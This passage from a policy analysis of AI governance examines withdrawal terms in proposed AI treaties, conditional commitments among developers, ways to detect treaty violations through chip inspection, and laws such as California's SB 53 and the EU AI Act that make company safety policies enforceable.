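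The possibility of exit may also affect how much governments promise. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) models governments that are unsure what policies they will want later, where the depth of an agreement affects the chance that one of them leaves. The best agreement in this model requires less than full cooperation, but enough that some government might later want to leave. If that is right, a worthwhile commitment carries some risk of abandonment, and a declaration that no government would ever want to leave probably requires too little.

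### Four months or twelve

Two proposals for an AI treaty set very different notice periods because they guard against different dangers. Finke, who proposes a cap on the computing power used to train a model, worries that a state outside the agreement could catch up. In his scenario, this state acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he recommends a notice period of four months. A member that gave notice when construction began would then be free of the cap by the time the outsider was ready to train. About 70 percent of the notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's sample are longer than four months.

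This calculation leaves little room for late discovery. A member that noticed the data centre two months after construction began would still be bound for two months after the centre opened. Members would have some extra time because the outsider would also need to train a model, but construction may become faster. Finke would include no withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

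He also recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A fixed term may make a strict limit easier to accept, because a government knows when it can reconsider without breaking its word. But developers who expect the treaty to lapse can prepare to race as soon as it does, and companies that want it to lapse know when to lobby.

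The second proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that regards superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a level many models had already exceeded, and move large clusters of AI chips into monitored sites.

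They mainly fear that a member will leave in order to race ahead in AI development. They therefore require twelve months' notice, which gives the other members time to certify that the departing one will be unable to build dangerous AI. During that year, the departing member must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable.

| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
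|---|---|---|
| Duration | Five years, with a possible two-year extension | Unlimited |
| Notice | Four months | Twelve months |
| Basis for the figure | How fast an outside rival could build a data centre | Time to dismantle the leaver's capacity |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests |
| Position after leaving | Free of the cap | No large chip clusters; open to sanctions, sabotage or attack if it pursues superintelligence |

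Scher and colleagues would let a state leave the treaty, but the state would still be barred from doing what the treaty forbids after it left. They acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties, and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

The strongest objection is that the clause relies on the departing state's cooperation just when that state has least reason to give it. A government that thinks its survival depends on advanced AI is very unlikely to surrender its chips first. The draft allows military strikes as a last resort, but striking the United States or China would be very dangerous because both have nuclear weapons. The clause would therefore restrain medium-sized states much better than the two leading states.

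Some other terms in the draft are more practical because they take effect before anyone leaves. The treaty's governing council could limit chip production so that no member stockpiles chips for a quick start after withdrawing. Members could sell AI chips to one another but not to non-members, so they would keep benefiting from staying. This restriction would put less pressure on the United States than on most states because Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, though it depends on a Taiwanese manufacturer.

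A short notice period seems better for a first agreement between the leading states. A state that could leave within months might accept inspections it would refuse if it could not leave, and those inspections would probably do more to keep it in the agreement than another eight months of notice.

### Promises that depend on others

A conditional promise protects a party from being the only one to hold back. The simplest kind takes effect only when enough others have joined. Suppose four developers would each pause training if the other three did, but none would pause alone. If they sign an agreement that binds them only once all four have signed, the first to sign does not risk being bound alone.

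The drawback is that the last party needed can demand concessions or block the agreement. Russia gained this power over the Kyoto Protocol after the United States refused to join. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests is still not in force thirty years later because it requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China, which have signed but never ratified it. A treaty that requires only a certain number of members avoids this veto, but may take effect without the members that matter most.

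Another kind of conditional promise changes the parties' obligations after it has taken effect. The naval treaty of 1936, for example, let its members exceed the limit on battleships if an outsider did, but only after they consulted one another.

OpenAI's competitor clause also loosens a safeguard when a rival is careless, but OpenAI wrote the clause alone, decides alone whether a rival has triggered it, and gets no promise from the rival in return. In a joint version, all the parties would accept the same trigger, and someone other than the party seeking relief would confirm that it had occurred. The Seoul signatories could agree, for example, not to lower a safeguard until a government testing institute had confirmed a rival's breach and the rival had had a month to correct it. The safeguard could also return automatically once the rival complied.

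Such a rule would improve on the present clauses, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that if one party's breach releases all the others, a single careless developer can end the whole arrangement. The drafters could limit the damage by relaxing only the safeguard that was breached, and only as far as the breach made it useless. The second is that competing companies that agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. Accusations that banks had done so helped bring down their climate alliance. Governments might have to approve the agreement, which would again leave it dependent on whoever holds office.

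### Detection and response

In Aarne and Petrie's model, the speed of detection can determine whether a side benefits from leaving an agreement. With their example values, keeping the agreement is worth 1. Breaking it is worth about 0.68 if the other side responds at once, but about 1.22 if a secret head start gives the side that breaks it first a 90 percent chance of winning. Faster detection can therefore make staying the better choice even if neither side becomes more trusting or more afraid of AI.

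Large violations are easier to catch than small ones. Aarne and Petrie consider inspectors who examine one in every thousand AI chips, chosen at random as they leave the factory. If a state has tampered with 1,000 chips, the inspectors have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. With 3,000 chips, the same formula gives 95 percent. These figures hold only if the inspectors recognise tampering and the chips go through the inspected factory. But a state that wants a decisive lead needs many thousands of chips, which also use a lot of electricity and require staff who might talk.

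The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines several such methods. Outside monitored sites, it bans clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. It protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. A member accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's council calls for an inspection of a suspected site, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours.

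These deadlines are impressive, but the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. On a plain reading, either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own verification with help from their intelligence services. That may be enough for them, but smaller members would have to trust what the United States and China told them.

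Some designers want to go beyond detection and build the restrictions into the chips. A chip might block its own use in a forbidden training run, or stop working unless several governments regularly renewed its permission. A state that left the agreement could then lose the use of its own hardware, a far heavier penalty than any in existing AI commitments.

Aarne and Petrie think restrictions built into chips would probably make an agreement less stable than monitoring would. Under monitoring, all sides still have working chips, so if one breaks the agreement, the others can respond immediately. Under built-in restrictions, a state that secretly found a way around them could race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted. It might also refuse to renew permission for those chips. Letting a majority of governments extend existing permissions would reduce this danger, but a group of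 them could then secretly keep its own chips on older, looser rules.

Monitoring can protect the other states only if they have time to respond to a violation. If a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, only built-in restrictions would protect the others. Aarne and Petrie consider such a rapid advantage implausible at present. But if monitoring failed to deter a violation, every side would still have the hardware for an immediate and dangerous race.

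For detection to deter violations, the violator must also expect a response. The United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty five years before leaving it, so Russia had little to fear from discovery in the meantime. Many existing AI promises also concern things that no chip can record, such as whether a commander used proper judgement before an attack. To check those, outsiders would need access to people and documents, which armed forces rarely allow.

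### Laws that hold companies to their policies

A legislature can turn a company's published safety policy into a legal duty. California did this with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework or a materially false statement about it.

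Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own safety policy violates the law. It can still lawfully abandon a promise by weakening the policy, provided it publishes and justifies the change, because the law specifies which topics the policy must cover but sets no minimum level of safety.

Anthropic's case also shows how any company can get around the law by making its boldest promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, with SB 53 in force, it dropped the pledge to pause from the voluntary policy. The law may encourage this split, since each promise a company adds to its legal framework is another it could break.

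In an early dispute over a policy's wording, The Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cyber-attacks, and the group read the company's framework as requiring safeguards at that risk level against misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The accusation is not a legal finding, and only the attorney general can take such a case to court. But if OpenAI's reading is right, a vague policy can protect the company that wrote it even when the law makes the policy binding.

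The fines are also small. A company just above the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for one violation, and the largest developers would pay a far smaller share. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main penalty may be the publicity of a lawsuit, which could worry investors and business customers more than the fine.

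The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI go further, because the basic duty does not depend on what a company has promised. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms the models could cause. Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. The code requires signatories to have a safety framework with criteria for acceptable risk and to send updates to the EU's AI Office. A developer that weakens its framework must still assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act. The Act also applies to Meta, which refused to sign the code.

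Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power is so new that there is little enforcement to judge. The strongest objection to the European approach is that "acceptable" risk is open to dispute, and a developer will usually know more about its model than the officials judging it. A company could also keep its newest model out of Europe, though it would lose a very large market.

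A later legislature can repeal any of these laws. Congress could also override the state laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI rules. But repeal takes a public vote, and a developer that sells in California, New York and the EU would still have to meet the European duties if both states repealed their laws.
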